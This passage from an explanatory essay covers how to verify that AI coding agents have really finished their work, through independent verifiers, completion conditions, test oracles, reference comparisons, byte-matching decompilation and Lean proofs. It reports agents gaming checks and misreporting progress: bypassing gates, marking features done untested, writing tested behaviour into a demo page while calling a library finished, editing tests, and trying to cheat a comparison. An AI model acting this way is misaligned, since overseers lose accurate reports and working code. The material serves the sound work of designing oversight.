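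If all the trials were independent, a split of 14 to 2 would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the 1,800 trials covered only 24 tasks, so a few difficult tasks could account for most of the difference. The gated loop may also have benefited from its other rules about evidence, not just from the reviewer's power to block. The result is good support for giving the verifier authority, but it comes from the system's developers and needs repeating with other models and tasks.

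An agent that can choose whether to go through a gate still holds part of the halt authority. Meiklejohn also learned this, on a smaller scale. His first gate was partly an instruction, in a file that agents read, saying they could run a certain script. He came to see this as the kind of failure the gate was supposed to prevent. Even after he wrote an installer for the gate, agents kept sending code without a permit or with a broken one, and each patch exposed another gap.

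A verifier's authority can also prevent good work from finishing. Zhao and colleagues compared LoopSkill with two simpler setups on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software repairs. Each run had a 30-minute limit, which included the time spent on LoopSkill's own procedures. A separate test then checked the code. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19.

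None of the 19 LoopSkill runs completed the system's closing procedure, so it didn't record even the seven correct solutions as finished. On the 18 tasks with scores for both, plain review solved every task that LoopSkill solved, plus four more, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing early results, and they describe it as exploratory.

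LoopSkill stopped whenever its records disagreed, and language models did much of the work of producing those records. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary code should handle the record-keeping, leaving the model to solve the task. Their results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because one study counts bad work that gets through and the other counts good work that gets finished. A team needs both counts, because a gate that blocks everything would let no bad work through but would also prevent good work from being finished.

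A verifier should be tested before its verdicts become binding. Nguyen and Tran ran an experimental policy checker alongside their main gate without letting it affect decisions. Of the 518 cases it would have blocked, only two should have been blocked, so they kept it advisory. Their main gate approved 99.5% of 1,800 recorded completion checks, but that figure doesn't show how many of the tasks were actually complete, and only 17 of the checks came from production.

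### What the verifier can see

An independent verifier with full authority may still lack the facts it needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that tried to increase sign-ups on a website. A program simulated the visitors and calculated sign-ups from the page's size, whether it had a clear button, the number of steps in the process and the amount of text visitors had to read. The agent ran on a separate network and couldn't reach the simulator.

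The researchers kept the agent, its tools and its task the same and changed how the loop judged each proposed edit. In one arm, the loop accepted an edit if the agent said it was an improvement. In another, a stronger model judged the edit after reading the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. The researchers instructed this model to reject edits by default and warned it about decorative additions. In the last arm, the loop accepted an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose. The loop undid every rejected edit before the agent continued.

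Each arm had 18 edits, six in each of three runs. The agent claimed that every edit was an improvement. Each arm happened to have the same number of real improvements, eight of the 18.

| Who or what judged the edits | Edits accepted | Accepted edits that did not help | Real improvements rejected | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| A separate judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
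| The outside measurement | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

All the runs started from 33.3 sign-ups. The last row has no errors by definition, because the same measurement was used to judge the edits and to determine whether they were improvements. A strong, sceptical judge still accepted four harmful edits and refused three helpful ones.

In one case the agent added a styled banner and a list of benefits. The judge assessed the change as clean and predicted that it would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. The judge could measure the page but not how strongly visitors would react to its size.

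Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose requirements it could check in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no errors on this task, so its trouble on the first one seems to have come from missing information rather than poor judgement. The loop that relied on the agent's own report still went wrong, and half the edits it accepted achieved nothing.

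The outside measurement also gave the agent the number of sign-ups after each edit. When the researchers withheld this number and told the agent only whether the loop had accepted its edit, the average final result was 110.0 instead of 113.0. Most of the benefit probably came from blocking bad edits, but three runs per arm are too few to be sure.

The exact percentages mean little outside this experiment, because the researchers chose how the simulated visitors behaved. They also changed their definition of a false acceptance. Their registered draft counted only accepted edits that had no effect, which gave every arm a score of zero because all the bad edits did harm. Counting harmful edits makes more sense, but the result is best treated as exploratory.

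An outside measurement can also be a poor guide to what people want. When the agent removed the email confirmation step for visitors, simulated sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the edit because it would allow unverified accounts. The experiment counted the rejection as a mistake, though a business might well agree with the judge.

The shop's gate could therefore satisfy every independence condition and still miss the invoice error. A model that reads the new code without the worker's explanation may accept totals in cents. To catch the error, it needs the old invoice or other evidence of what the customer owed.

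### Shared blind spots

Suppose the shop used the same model to write the invoice gate last month and to migrate the payment code tonight. The gate is a separate program in a protected file, and it doesn't receive the worker's transcript, so it meets all three conditions. But if the model tends to overlook refunds, it may have left them out of both the gate and the new code. The gate would then pass the faulty code because it doesn't check refunds.

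The conditions set by Bhardwaj and colleagues ensure what they call structural independence. They distinguish this from statistical independence, which would mean that a mistake by the worker doesn't make a mistake by the gate more likely. Their proof about "done" needs only structural independence, but a reader who sees "independent review" may assume both.

In related work, two copies of one model worked in sequence, the first handing over to the second. In 90% of the missions where at least one copy failed, both did. Using a different model weakened the correlation between their failures, but changing the vendor alone did not. The 90% figure may overstate the problem for gates, because both copies were workers and a bad handover from the first could have caused the second to fail. Changing the model may help only partly, because different models on BOBA-Bench often first failed on the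 same request.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a test in which one model writes faulty work and the researchers run it through gates written by that model and by another. If the first model's own gates let more faults through, a harness should record which model wrote each gate and flag any gate written by the same model that did the work.

For regressions, checking against the old shop's invoices can avoid the problem, because they come from a program that neither the worker nor the gate's author has just written. New requirements have no such record, and two unrelated models working from the same vague request may both leave out the admin tool.

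## Turning a request into a completion condition

Suppose the shop's developer next asks an agent to "make checkout faster". Even a fully independent verifier can't decide whether the agent has done this, because the request doesn't specify how much faster checkout must be, how to measure it, or what the agent may give up. An agent that saved two milliseconds by skipping the fraud check would satisfy the request as worded.

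### From a wish to a measurement

OpenAI's guide to goals in its Codex agent has an almost identical example. It recommends settling six things before the run starts:

| Part of the goal | What it settles | For the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | 95% of checkout requests take less than 120 milliseconds |
| Verification surface | What evidence proves it | The checkout benchmark |
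| Constraints | What must not get worse | Every test in the correctness suite still passes |
| Boundaries | What the agent may use | The checkout service, the benchmark's sample data and related tests |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next attempt | Record what changed, what the benchmark showed and the best next experiment |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up, and what to report | If the benchmark can't run or no valid path remains, report the attempts, the evidence, the obstacle and what would remove it |

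Engineers call the number in the first row p95 latency. Stating the goal this way lets a verifier reject results that would sound like success in a closing message. The task isn't done if p95 latency falls from 180 to only 135 milliseconds, even though checkout is faster, or if it falls below 120 but a correctness test fails.

OpenAI's boundaries let the agent use the benchmark's sample data but don't forbid changing it, so an agent could get under 120 milliseconds by cutting every sample order to a single item. The sample data should be on the list of protected files. Timings also vary from run to run, so the developer should fix the machine, the load and the number of runs so that one lucky measurement doesn't end the task.

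A goal can also be too narrow or too broad. OpenAI's example of a goal that is too narrow is "fix the failing checkout test", which may rule out the real repair if the fault is in another component. "Improve the whole system" is too broad because it gives a verifier nothing to check.

The condition must also suit the verifier. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the model that judges the condition reads only the conversation and can't run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the worker's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without an error. The same condition is stronger when the gate runs the command itself.

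Users can't count on the agent to ask about what they left out. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents working from incomplete instructions rarely asked for clarification when the constraints were unclear. It recommends stating which data the agent may open and which changes need approval, then describing the deliverable. "Make checkout faster" could be a request for a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change.

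### Feature lists and stage contracts

A single measurement can show whether a request for speed has been met, but a request to build a whole application implies hundreds of conditions, most of which the user never wrote down. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways Claude failed at such requests. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, or in a later session it saw that some features existed and declared the job done.

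Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session write a list of features before any other session wrote code. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing. An entry for the shop might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "A customer can pay with a saved card",
  "steps": [
    "Log in and add an item to the basket",
    "Choose the saved card and pay",
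    "Reload the page and check that the order is still there"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Each later session picked one failing feature, built it, tested it and changed the last line to `true`. A new session could no longer mistake a half-built application for a finished one, because the file showed what was missing. Anthropic chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite or delete entries in a JSON file than in an ordinary text document. It also told the models that removing or editing tests was "unacceptable".

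The list defined the completion condition, but the worker still decided when to change each entry from failing to passing. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of the project, Claude tended to mark features complete without trying them as a user would. Giving it a browser to test with helped a great deal. Features that relied on the browser's built-in pop-up alerts still had more bugs because the testing tool couldn't see those alerts.

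A long list written at the start can also be wrong. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic engineers, reports that later sessions sometimes had to carry out mistaken design decisions because of the early lists.

In Anthropic's harness of March 2026, a planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It described only the product and its broad design and left the details for later, because an early technical error would spread to everything built on it. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would build and how to verify it. A separate evaluator reviewed the proposal for excessive scope, weak tests and missing cases. The two exchanged files until they agreed, and the builder started writing code only after that.

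The planner specified 16 features in ten stages for a program that lets users make retro video games. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. Because the criteria were so detailed, the builder could tell from a failed one which behaviour to repair. When a stronger model became available, Anthropic dropped the stages and had the evaluator judge the whole build at the end. It kept the planner because a builder working from the request alone attempted less.

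A person can specify the parts of a task that stay fixed and let the agent plan the stages. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a 25-hour run in which Codex built a design tool of about 30,000 lines. The specification listed goals, non-goals (things the agent should not build), hard constraints and a "Done when" section. Codex turned this into milestones, each with acceptance criteria and commands to check them, and had to repair any failure before moving on.

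### Evidence for every part of an answer

Some tasks produce an answer instead of a program. Suppose the shop's owner asks how much German sales changed between June and July. An agent might query the wrong country, lose the July figure to an error, or subtract incorrectly, and still reply with a plausible number.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination for such tasks. The agent can finish only by submitting a certificate that links every required part of the answer to recorded tool calls. A program then checks the certificate against requirements that the agent didn't write. For the sales question, the requirements might be:

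```
required slot:    change in sales, June to July
allowed method:   July total minus June total
evidence needed:  one successful sales query per month
scope:            Germany only
tolerance:        €0.01
```

The process has five steps:

1. As the agent works, the harness stores a receipt for each tool call. The receipt holds fingerprints of the request and the response, whether the call succeeded, and which country and dates it covered.
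2. When the agent wants to stop, it fills each required slot with a value, the receipts that support it and the operation that produced it.
3. The verifier confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this set of receipts, and that no required slot is empty.
4. It checks that each receipt exists, records a successful call, and has the right scope.
5. It repeats the calculation from the stored values and compares the result with the agent's.

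If the receipts show €41,200 for June and €43,900 for July, a certificate that gives the difference as €2,700 passes. One that used Austrian sales for June would fail the fourth step, and one that gave €3,700 would fail the fifth. If a certificate fails, the agent gets the reason and goes back to work. The agent must choose its operation from a fixed list, which includes sums, differences, ratios and rankings, so it can't supply a calculation designed to return a particular number.

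Liu first tested the verifier on 36 tasks, each with eight deliberate faults, which gave 288 cases where the agent should have kept working. The verifier approved none of these cases and accepted all 36 sound answers. A completion critic from an existing agent program approved 252 of the faulty cases. A language model that read the full record approved 56 and refused 18 of the 36 sound answers. However, Liu had matched the faults to the verifier's checks, so the verifier was expected to approve few or none of the faulty cases.

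Turning off only the repeated calculation let through all 36 altered values, and turning off only the check for empty slots let through all 36 incomplete answers. Turning off only the check for failed calls made no difference because other checks caught the same faults.

In a second experiment, agents could continue working after a rejection. The main analysis covered 22 new tasks, each started three times from a finished state and three times from an unfinished one.

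| What decided when to stop | Unfinished starts that ended too early | All runs that ended with a supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| The existing critic and its surrounding controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| A language model reading the full record | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Liu's verifier | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The stricter rule did not reduce the number of supported answers. Compared with the existing critic and controller, it used about 4,650 more tokens per run and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. This is good evidence that the method works for lookups and calculations over made-up data, but it doesn't show that a certificate could cover a change to a large program, where no short list of operations reproduces the result.

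Liu's guarantee also assumes that the harness recorded the tool calls faithfully and that the requirements state what the user wanted. If the owner meant sales after refunds but the requirements don't mention refunds, the certificate for €2,700 passes every check even though the answer is wrong.

### What the condition leaves out

An omission matters more once the worker can see the check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table for websites as a library that other programs could use. The 222 browser tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The agents could never read the tests' code, but in 12 of the 18 runs they could run the tests and see which ones failed.

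In the six runs without access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In 11 of the other 12 runs, the agents used the tests, and all 11 scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent put the whole table in a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and reported the job as implemented. The written task had explicitly asked for reusable parts instead of a demonstration.

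The tests correctly checked how the table behaved, but they didn't check where the code was located, which was half of the request. Ma and colleagues found the fault by examining the delivered code, and confirmed it by disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests. Where the agent had bypassed the library, the score didn't change. A completion condition could reject the work if the tests still pass with the library disabled.

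### Who should write it

It is most convenient to have the worker write the tests, since it has read the code and can write them in minutes. Cuadron and Gupta measured the quality of such tests by having four models write test suites from a specification alone, then running the suites on code known to be right or wrong. The suites passed the correct human code in only 30% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. They caught between 13% and 84% of the wrong implementations, though the second range comes from only 7 to 20 projects per model. As a completion condition, these suites would have rejected correct work roughly half the time or more and accepted some wrong work.

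Even a worker that understands the task may write a weak condition. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had a model build three small web services from precise specifications, five times each. Its code was correct in all 15 runs. They then introduced 46 faults, and the builder's own tests caught 85% of them. A fresh copy of the same model caught 91% when working only from the specification, and 95% once it had also read the code.

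The builder's tests missed some behaviour that it had implemented correctly. In one service, a key that prevents double payments had to belong to the user, not the login session. The builder got this right every time but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. The fresh copy's advantage came from two of the three services, and most faults were easy enough for everyone to catch.

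Sion and April also deliberately left some points in one specification open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The copies that worked from the specification before seeing any code often asked about two of these points, but the builder never did. This is a good reason to have someone other than the worker write the condition, because a worker that has to produce code will settle an open question, often without mentioning it.

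A separate author can write the completion condition before any code exists to influence it. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, another agent writes the acceptance criteria from the finished specification before any game exists. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives the condition from the documents the worker receives. Its system links each requirement to its source text and makes the requirement binding only if it is mandatory and the system can reliably check it. Ambiguous or subjective requirements remain as advice. This avoids blocking work over a guess, but a run can satisfy every binding requirement and still miss part of what the user asked for.

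The user knows best what the request meant but may not read a long plan carefully. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six described skimming agents' plans, limiting their time on them or passing straight through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, and one had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". They then built a plan editor in which users could challenge single assumptions and add acceptance criteria. In a trial with 16 developers, the editor drew their attention towards what the software should do and how to verify it, but reviewing took longer than with the agents' usual plans.

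One sensible approach is to have a separate agent draft the condition and list its open questions, which the user answers before approving the result. Sion and April propose this under the name Verification Contract. In their example, the requirement that users can read only their own documents becomes four claims that a test could disprove, including that nobody can read a document without logging in and that a deleted document never reappears. One open question in the draft is whether an administrator may read everything. The study didn't test the contract itself, and none of its verifiers asked about administrators, so the user still has to look for missing questions.

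In Anthropic's stage contracts, by contrast, the builder drafts the terms and the evaluator raises objections. This can catch weak tests, but neither agent can answer for the user when the specification leaves a question open.

### When to freeze it and who may change it

The completion condition should be set before the worker starts. Teaching slides from UT Austin advise developers to choose the evidence that will decide whether the work is done before making any edits, "before you have a diff to like" (a diff is a list of changes to code). The slides treat approval of the plan and approval of the result as separate decisions, because people who liked the plan tend to accept the result.

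Some frozen conditions will turn out to be impossible to meet. Suppose the shop's card processor takes 150 milliseconds to answer, and every checkout waits for it. Then no change to the shop's code will bring p95 latency under 120 milliseconds. It may be sensible to measure only the shop's share of the time, but a worker allowed to change the condition this way could also exclude anything else it found hard to speed up. The worker should instead report that it is blocked and propose the change, and the developer should decide.

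The approved condition belongs on the list of protected files. In *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of one developer's system, the developer recalls protecting files after agents modified tests or gates.

The worker should still be able to dispute a check. Sion and April let the builder reject a reported failure that contradicted the specification. In one run, the builder pointed out that the harness was calling some of the verifier's tests incorrectly, so they failed on any program. The builder was right and left its code unchanged. Allowing such an objection doesn't require letting the worker delete the test.

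An amendment also makes earlier verdicts out of date. If the developer lowers the target from 120 to 100 milliseconds, yesterday's pass at 115 no longer counts. Li and colleagues' system therefore ties each result to the version of the check as well as the version of the work. Developers can also add conditions after release, for example when a customer pays twice because of a case nobody had listed. Removing an old test is harder, since the test may protect behaviour that somebody still relies on.

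### Design and research

Some requests have no measurement that settles them. Anthropic met this problem when it asked Claude to design websites. Asking "is this design beautiful?" gave inconsistent answers, so the evaluator scored each page on four criteria instead:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and stock components.
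- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and other technical basics are sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can find what they need and complete their tasks.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the first two criteria counted for more. Scored examples brought the evaluator's judgement closer to that of the engineer who wrote the rubric.

A rubric like this makes judgements more consistent and shows the worker what to improve. It also steers the work toward its author's taste, sometimes by accident. When the criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the designs grew more alike. A rising score is also not enough to decide when to stop. The engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds per design and regularly preferred a version from a middle round over the final one. A harness for design work should therefore keep every version and let a person choose.

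A broad criterion is easier to judge when it is split into smaller questions. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) uses only yes-or-no questions that a human auditor could answer from the record. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" qualifies, but a question about compliance with every relevant regulation needs to be split first. A third answer, "not applicable", covers both questions that don't apply and questions that can't be answered from the record. A gate should distinguish these cases, because the second may mean evidence is missing. Small questions can't capture everything, so a page may pass each one and still look dull.

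Research poses a different problem, because an honest investigation may not confirm what the user hoped. If the condition is "reproduce this paper", the agent can finish only by succeeding or by overstating its results. OpenAI's guide describes a better goal for reproducing a paper on using neural networks to limit financial risk. Codex had to attempt every headline result and end with a report that separated what it had reproduced, what it had only approximated, what was blocked and what remained uncertain.

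Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations and trained new networks that came close to several of the paper's results. It couldn't repeat the original training exactly because the paper didn't provide the random seeds, the training data or the saved networks. The report therefore listed these results as approximate and named the missing material. Under the simpler goal, Codex could easily have reported a close match as a full reproduction.

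With such a condition, a verifier can check whether the report covers every headline claim, whether the calculation behind each confirmed result runs, and whether each blocked entry names the missing input. The last check matters most, because an agent can easily label work "blocked" when it was only difficult. The agent should have to list what it tried, and the verifier should confirm that the missing input is unavailable.

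The same kind of report suits software. In an example that Sion and April wrote for a payment service, the report marks the access rules as verified and the rule against double payments as violated, and it includes the sequence of requests that caused two charges. It lists simultaneous retries on several servers as not verified, because the test environment couldn't reproduce them. It gives no overall score, since the researchers know of no sound way to combine such different evidence. The person releasing the software has to decide whether the untested case is an acceptable risk.

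## Deterministic checkers and reference oracles

Once a team has written a completion condition, something has to check it. For much of a programming task the obvious candidate is a deterministic checker, such as a compiler or a stable test suite. These programs are cheap to run, and a confident closing message has no effect on them. But they differ a great deal in what a pass establishes. The invoice that rose from €40 to €4,000 would get past several of them:

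| Checker | What a pass establishes | Does it catch the €4,000 invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The code compiles | No |
| Type checker | The code uses every value as its declared type allows | Only if euros and cents have different types |
| Linter | The code contains none of a list of suspicious patterns | No |
| Schema check | The output has the required fields in the required form | No, since 4,000 is a valid amount |
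| Example-based test | Chosen inputs give the expected outputs | Only if a test covers invoices |
| Property-based test | A general rule held for every input tried | Only with the right rule |
| Comparison with a trusted program | Both programs gave the same output for every input tried | Yes, if the inputs include an order |
| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from its assumptions | Only if the statement covers invoice amounts |

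### Exit codes, types and tests

Most of these checkers report their result as an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. Anthropic advises teams to run their checks through a single command, such as `make test`, that returns a non-zero code on failure, so the harness has to read only one number.

A checker can still misread an exit code. In most shells, `make test | tail -20` returns the exit code of `tail`, the command that prints the last twenty lines, so a run with failing tests counts as a success. Sometimes a checker also needs more than two outcomes. Bhardwaj and colleagues point to Terraform, a tool for managing servers, whose planning command has three exit codes because a two-way signal can't distinguish "succeeded with changes" from "failed".

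The shop's compiler accepted the faulty invoice because the code stores euros and cents as plain numbers. If the developer had declared `Euros` and `Cents` as separate types, the type checker would have rejected any function that used one in place of the other. A type checker catches more errors when programmers put more meaning into the types. An agent could still get past it by adding an explicit conversion, but a linter could look for new conversions like this. A schema check constrains data in the way types constrain code. It can require every invoice to have a customer number, a date and a positive total, but the faulty invoice has all three and would pass.

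An example-based test goes further because it specifies the right answer for a particular case. For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends having the agent first write a test that reproduces the bug, and confirming that the test fails for the expected reason. The team then saves the test and blocks edits to it before asking for the repair. Anthropic calls such a test "proof the bug is gone", which is a little strong, since an agent could write code that handles the tested case correctly and every other case wrongly. But seeing the test fail first does rule out a test that would have passed without the repair.

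### The test oracle problem

Someone had to know that the order should cost €40. Working out one total by hand is easy, but a program can generate a million orders overnight, with every mix of discounts, taxes and refunds, and nobody will work out all those totals by hand. Testers call the difficulty of knowing the right output for a given input the test oracle problem.

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage that DevelopSense quotes, he wrote that testing requires "an external mechanism" for checking output, which might be a table, a set of hand-calculated values or an informal description of the design. The standard survey is by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the right answer comes from:

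- **Specified oracles (317 publications)** judge the program against a formal specification.
- **Derived oracles (245)** take the answer from something else that exists, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation.
- **Implicit oracles (76)** look for faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as a crash.
- **No automatic oracle (56)** leaves a person to judge the output, and the research tries to reduce the effort.

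Barr and colleagues also define soundness and completeness for oracles. A sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, so it makes no false accepts, while a complete oracle accepts all correct behaviour and so makes no false rejects. In general, no test oracle can be both. A crash detector rejects very little good work but accepts any wrong answer that doesn't cause a crash. Other checkers accept few wrong answers but reject more good work.

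One way around the problem is to test a rule that must hold whatever the right answer is. In property-based testing, a programmer writes the rule, and a tool generates hundreds of random inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For the shop, the rule might be that a full refund returns the customer's balance to what it was before the purchase. Because the inputs are random, two runs on the same code can give different verdicts, so a gate should fix the random seed, the number that determines which inputs the tool generates.

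Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, compares the outputs of two related runs. Nobody may know exactly which products a search for "shoes" should return, but adding a price limit should never add products to the list. Even a plausible relation can miss a fault. The broken shop passes a check that doubling the quantity doubles the invoice before discounts, because €8,000 is twice €4,000. A rule that the invoice must equal the amount charged to the card would have caught the fault.

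### Comparing with a trusted program

If a trusted program already does the same job, it can supply the right answer for any input. The tester runs both programs and compares their outputs. Anthropic's agents used GCC, an established compiler, this way when they wrote a new C compiler.

The comparison covers only the inputs somebody tried, so much of the work is finding inputs that reach every part of the program. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) describes a way to do this for programs that agents have translated into Java from COBOL, an old language still common in banks. The method runs the original and the translation side by side, with stand-ins for the outside systems they depend on. An agent searches for inputs that send the program down new branches. When the search stalls, an analyser identifies the condition blocking it, and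 the search continues from there.

Lingamneni tried this on three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. The tests reached nearly every branch of the two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in a company's internal one. The Java gave the same results as the COBOL in every accepted test. This is strong evidence that the two versions behave the same on the branches the tests reached, but it doesn't cover the other 8% of the internal program's branches.

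A trusted program can also expose bad tests. ProgramBench, a benchmark Meta released in May 2026, has an agent write a replacement for a compiled program that it can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, every test in the benchmark first had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. The first condition removes tests that require the wrong behaviour, and the second removes tests that any program would pass. The shop could screen its agents' tests the same way by running them on last month's version.

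The comparison can't find faults in the reference. If the old shop rounded tax wrongly, a new shop that repeats the error will pass and one that corrects it will fail. The developer also has to exclude differences that don't matter, such as the time printed on each invoice, without excluding any that do.

### Rebuilding games byte for byte

Old video games have given reference oracles a demanding trial. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and studios usually publish only the machine code. Hobbyists work backwards to source code that they can read and change, which they call decompilation. In the strict form, matching decompilation, the new source must produce exactly the same bytes as the original game. The loop for an agent is simple:

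```
for each function in the game:
    repeat:
        the agent writes source code for the function
        compile it with the original compiler and settings
        compare the result with the original machine code
        if every byte matches: keep it and move on
        otherwise: show the agent the differences
```

In October 2026, TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credited a run of finished and nearly finished games partly to this check, which lets agents work for hours without a person grading the results. It gave as much weight to better tools and to the five or six years of work that volunteers had already put into many of the projects.

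One project shows the results with and without the check. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

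The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented logic, left out parts they thought unnecessary and misjudged how the game laid out its data. They also replaced simple memory reads with far slower table lookups. The reviewing agent had the original game to compare against, but it let these changes through. Heumann gives two reasons. First, he had never defined "correct", and because he also wanted a modernised game, the reviewer didn't treat every departure from the original as a bug. Second, when a worker justified a departure in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the justification instead of checking the original.

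He then added an automatic pass-or-fail comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October the rebuilt game contained 99% of the original's functions, and 83% matched byte for byte. He estimated that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens and cost about €1,200 in subscriptions. He didn't run a comparable project without the check, so we don't know how much of the later progress came from it. But the first month is good evidence that a game can run and look right while much of its code is wrong.

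Byte matching is so strict that a function that behaves exactly like the original will fail if the compiler stores a value in a different register. A function that doesn't match therefore may or may not be faulty. The check would also reject a function whose security hole had been fixed. Heumann had wanted bug fixes and ports to other systems, but he postponed both to concentrate on the original behaviour.

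This strictness can stall a project. In February 2026, Lewis reported in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that his agents had matched around three quarters of the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* and then got stuck, "perhaps for good". He eventually finished it, after 596 days in all. He then completed the first *Snowboard Kids* in 84 days (*Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*). That game's original compiler made matching hard because a tiny change to the source could rearrange the registers throughout a function. About 4.8% of the commits that matched functions involved help from human experts, and Lewis writes that no amount of AI could have replaced these experts. He also had nearly two years of practice and better tools by then, and the game was smaller. A team of people rebuilt another game, *Pilotwings 64*, in 74 days.

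A match also doesn't guarantee good source code. Lewis, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that a good match should look like something a programmer of the period would plausibly have written, which the comparison can't test.

On 15 October the website decomp.dev, which tracked these projects, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, told users that AI could speed up the work considerably with the right guidance and code review, but had broken the community around it. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter's complaint that the progress percentages, which had once motivated volunteers, had become "a hollow numbers game". *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that in the end the site hid its public index and refused new entries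 but kept tracking existing projects. The percentages still counted matching code accurately, but they had never measured whether anyone understood the code or would maintain it.

### Proofs and what they prove

A proof can cover every possible input, while tests and comparisons cover only the inputs somebody tried. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and its proof, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author, which makes Lean well suited to checking work by AI systems.

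If an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing step, Lean issues a warning but not an error, so a harness that reads only the exit code may accept an incomplete proof. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`, and the gate should reject any proof that depends on an axiom the team hasn't approved.

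The harder part is the statement. Suppose the shop wants a proof that a discount can never make a total negative, and an agent submits this:

```
theorem total_never_negative (total discount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ total - discount := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the theorem. But `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which start at zero, and in Lean subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives zero. The theorem is therefore true of any two natural numbers, whatever the shop's code does. If that code allows negative numbers, a €50 voucher on a €40 order will still produce a total of minus €10.

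The same thing can happen in pure mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the file defines "prime" itself and mistakenly includes every odd number, the statement still reads correctly, but the proof takes one line, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would certify that the formal statement holds, but it can't check whether the definition matches what the mathematician meant.

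A person therefore has to read the theorem statement and every definition it relies on, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The reader can also test the definitions, for instance by proving in Lean that 9 is not prime. The statement and definitions then belong in the protected files, so that the agent supplies only the proof. For software, the theorem describes a model of the program, and the running code may differ from that model.

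### A checker for each level of the task

A task has requirements at several levels, and work can pass at one level and fail at another. The shop's agent changed thirty-eight calls correctly, one by one, and still broke the invoices. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose giving each level its own verifier. They take the idea from the V-model, a scheme in software engineering that matches each stage of design with a stage of testing. One of their examples is a program whose timestamps lose their time zone:

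| Level | What it specifies | What its verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The reported fault and a test that shows it | That test now passes, and the patch fixes the fault itself, not only the test |
| Decomposition | Which files change and how they must fit together | The rest of the test suite still passes |
| Step | A single edit | The edit applies, the file parses and the edit's own tests pass |

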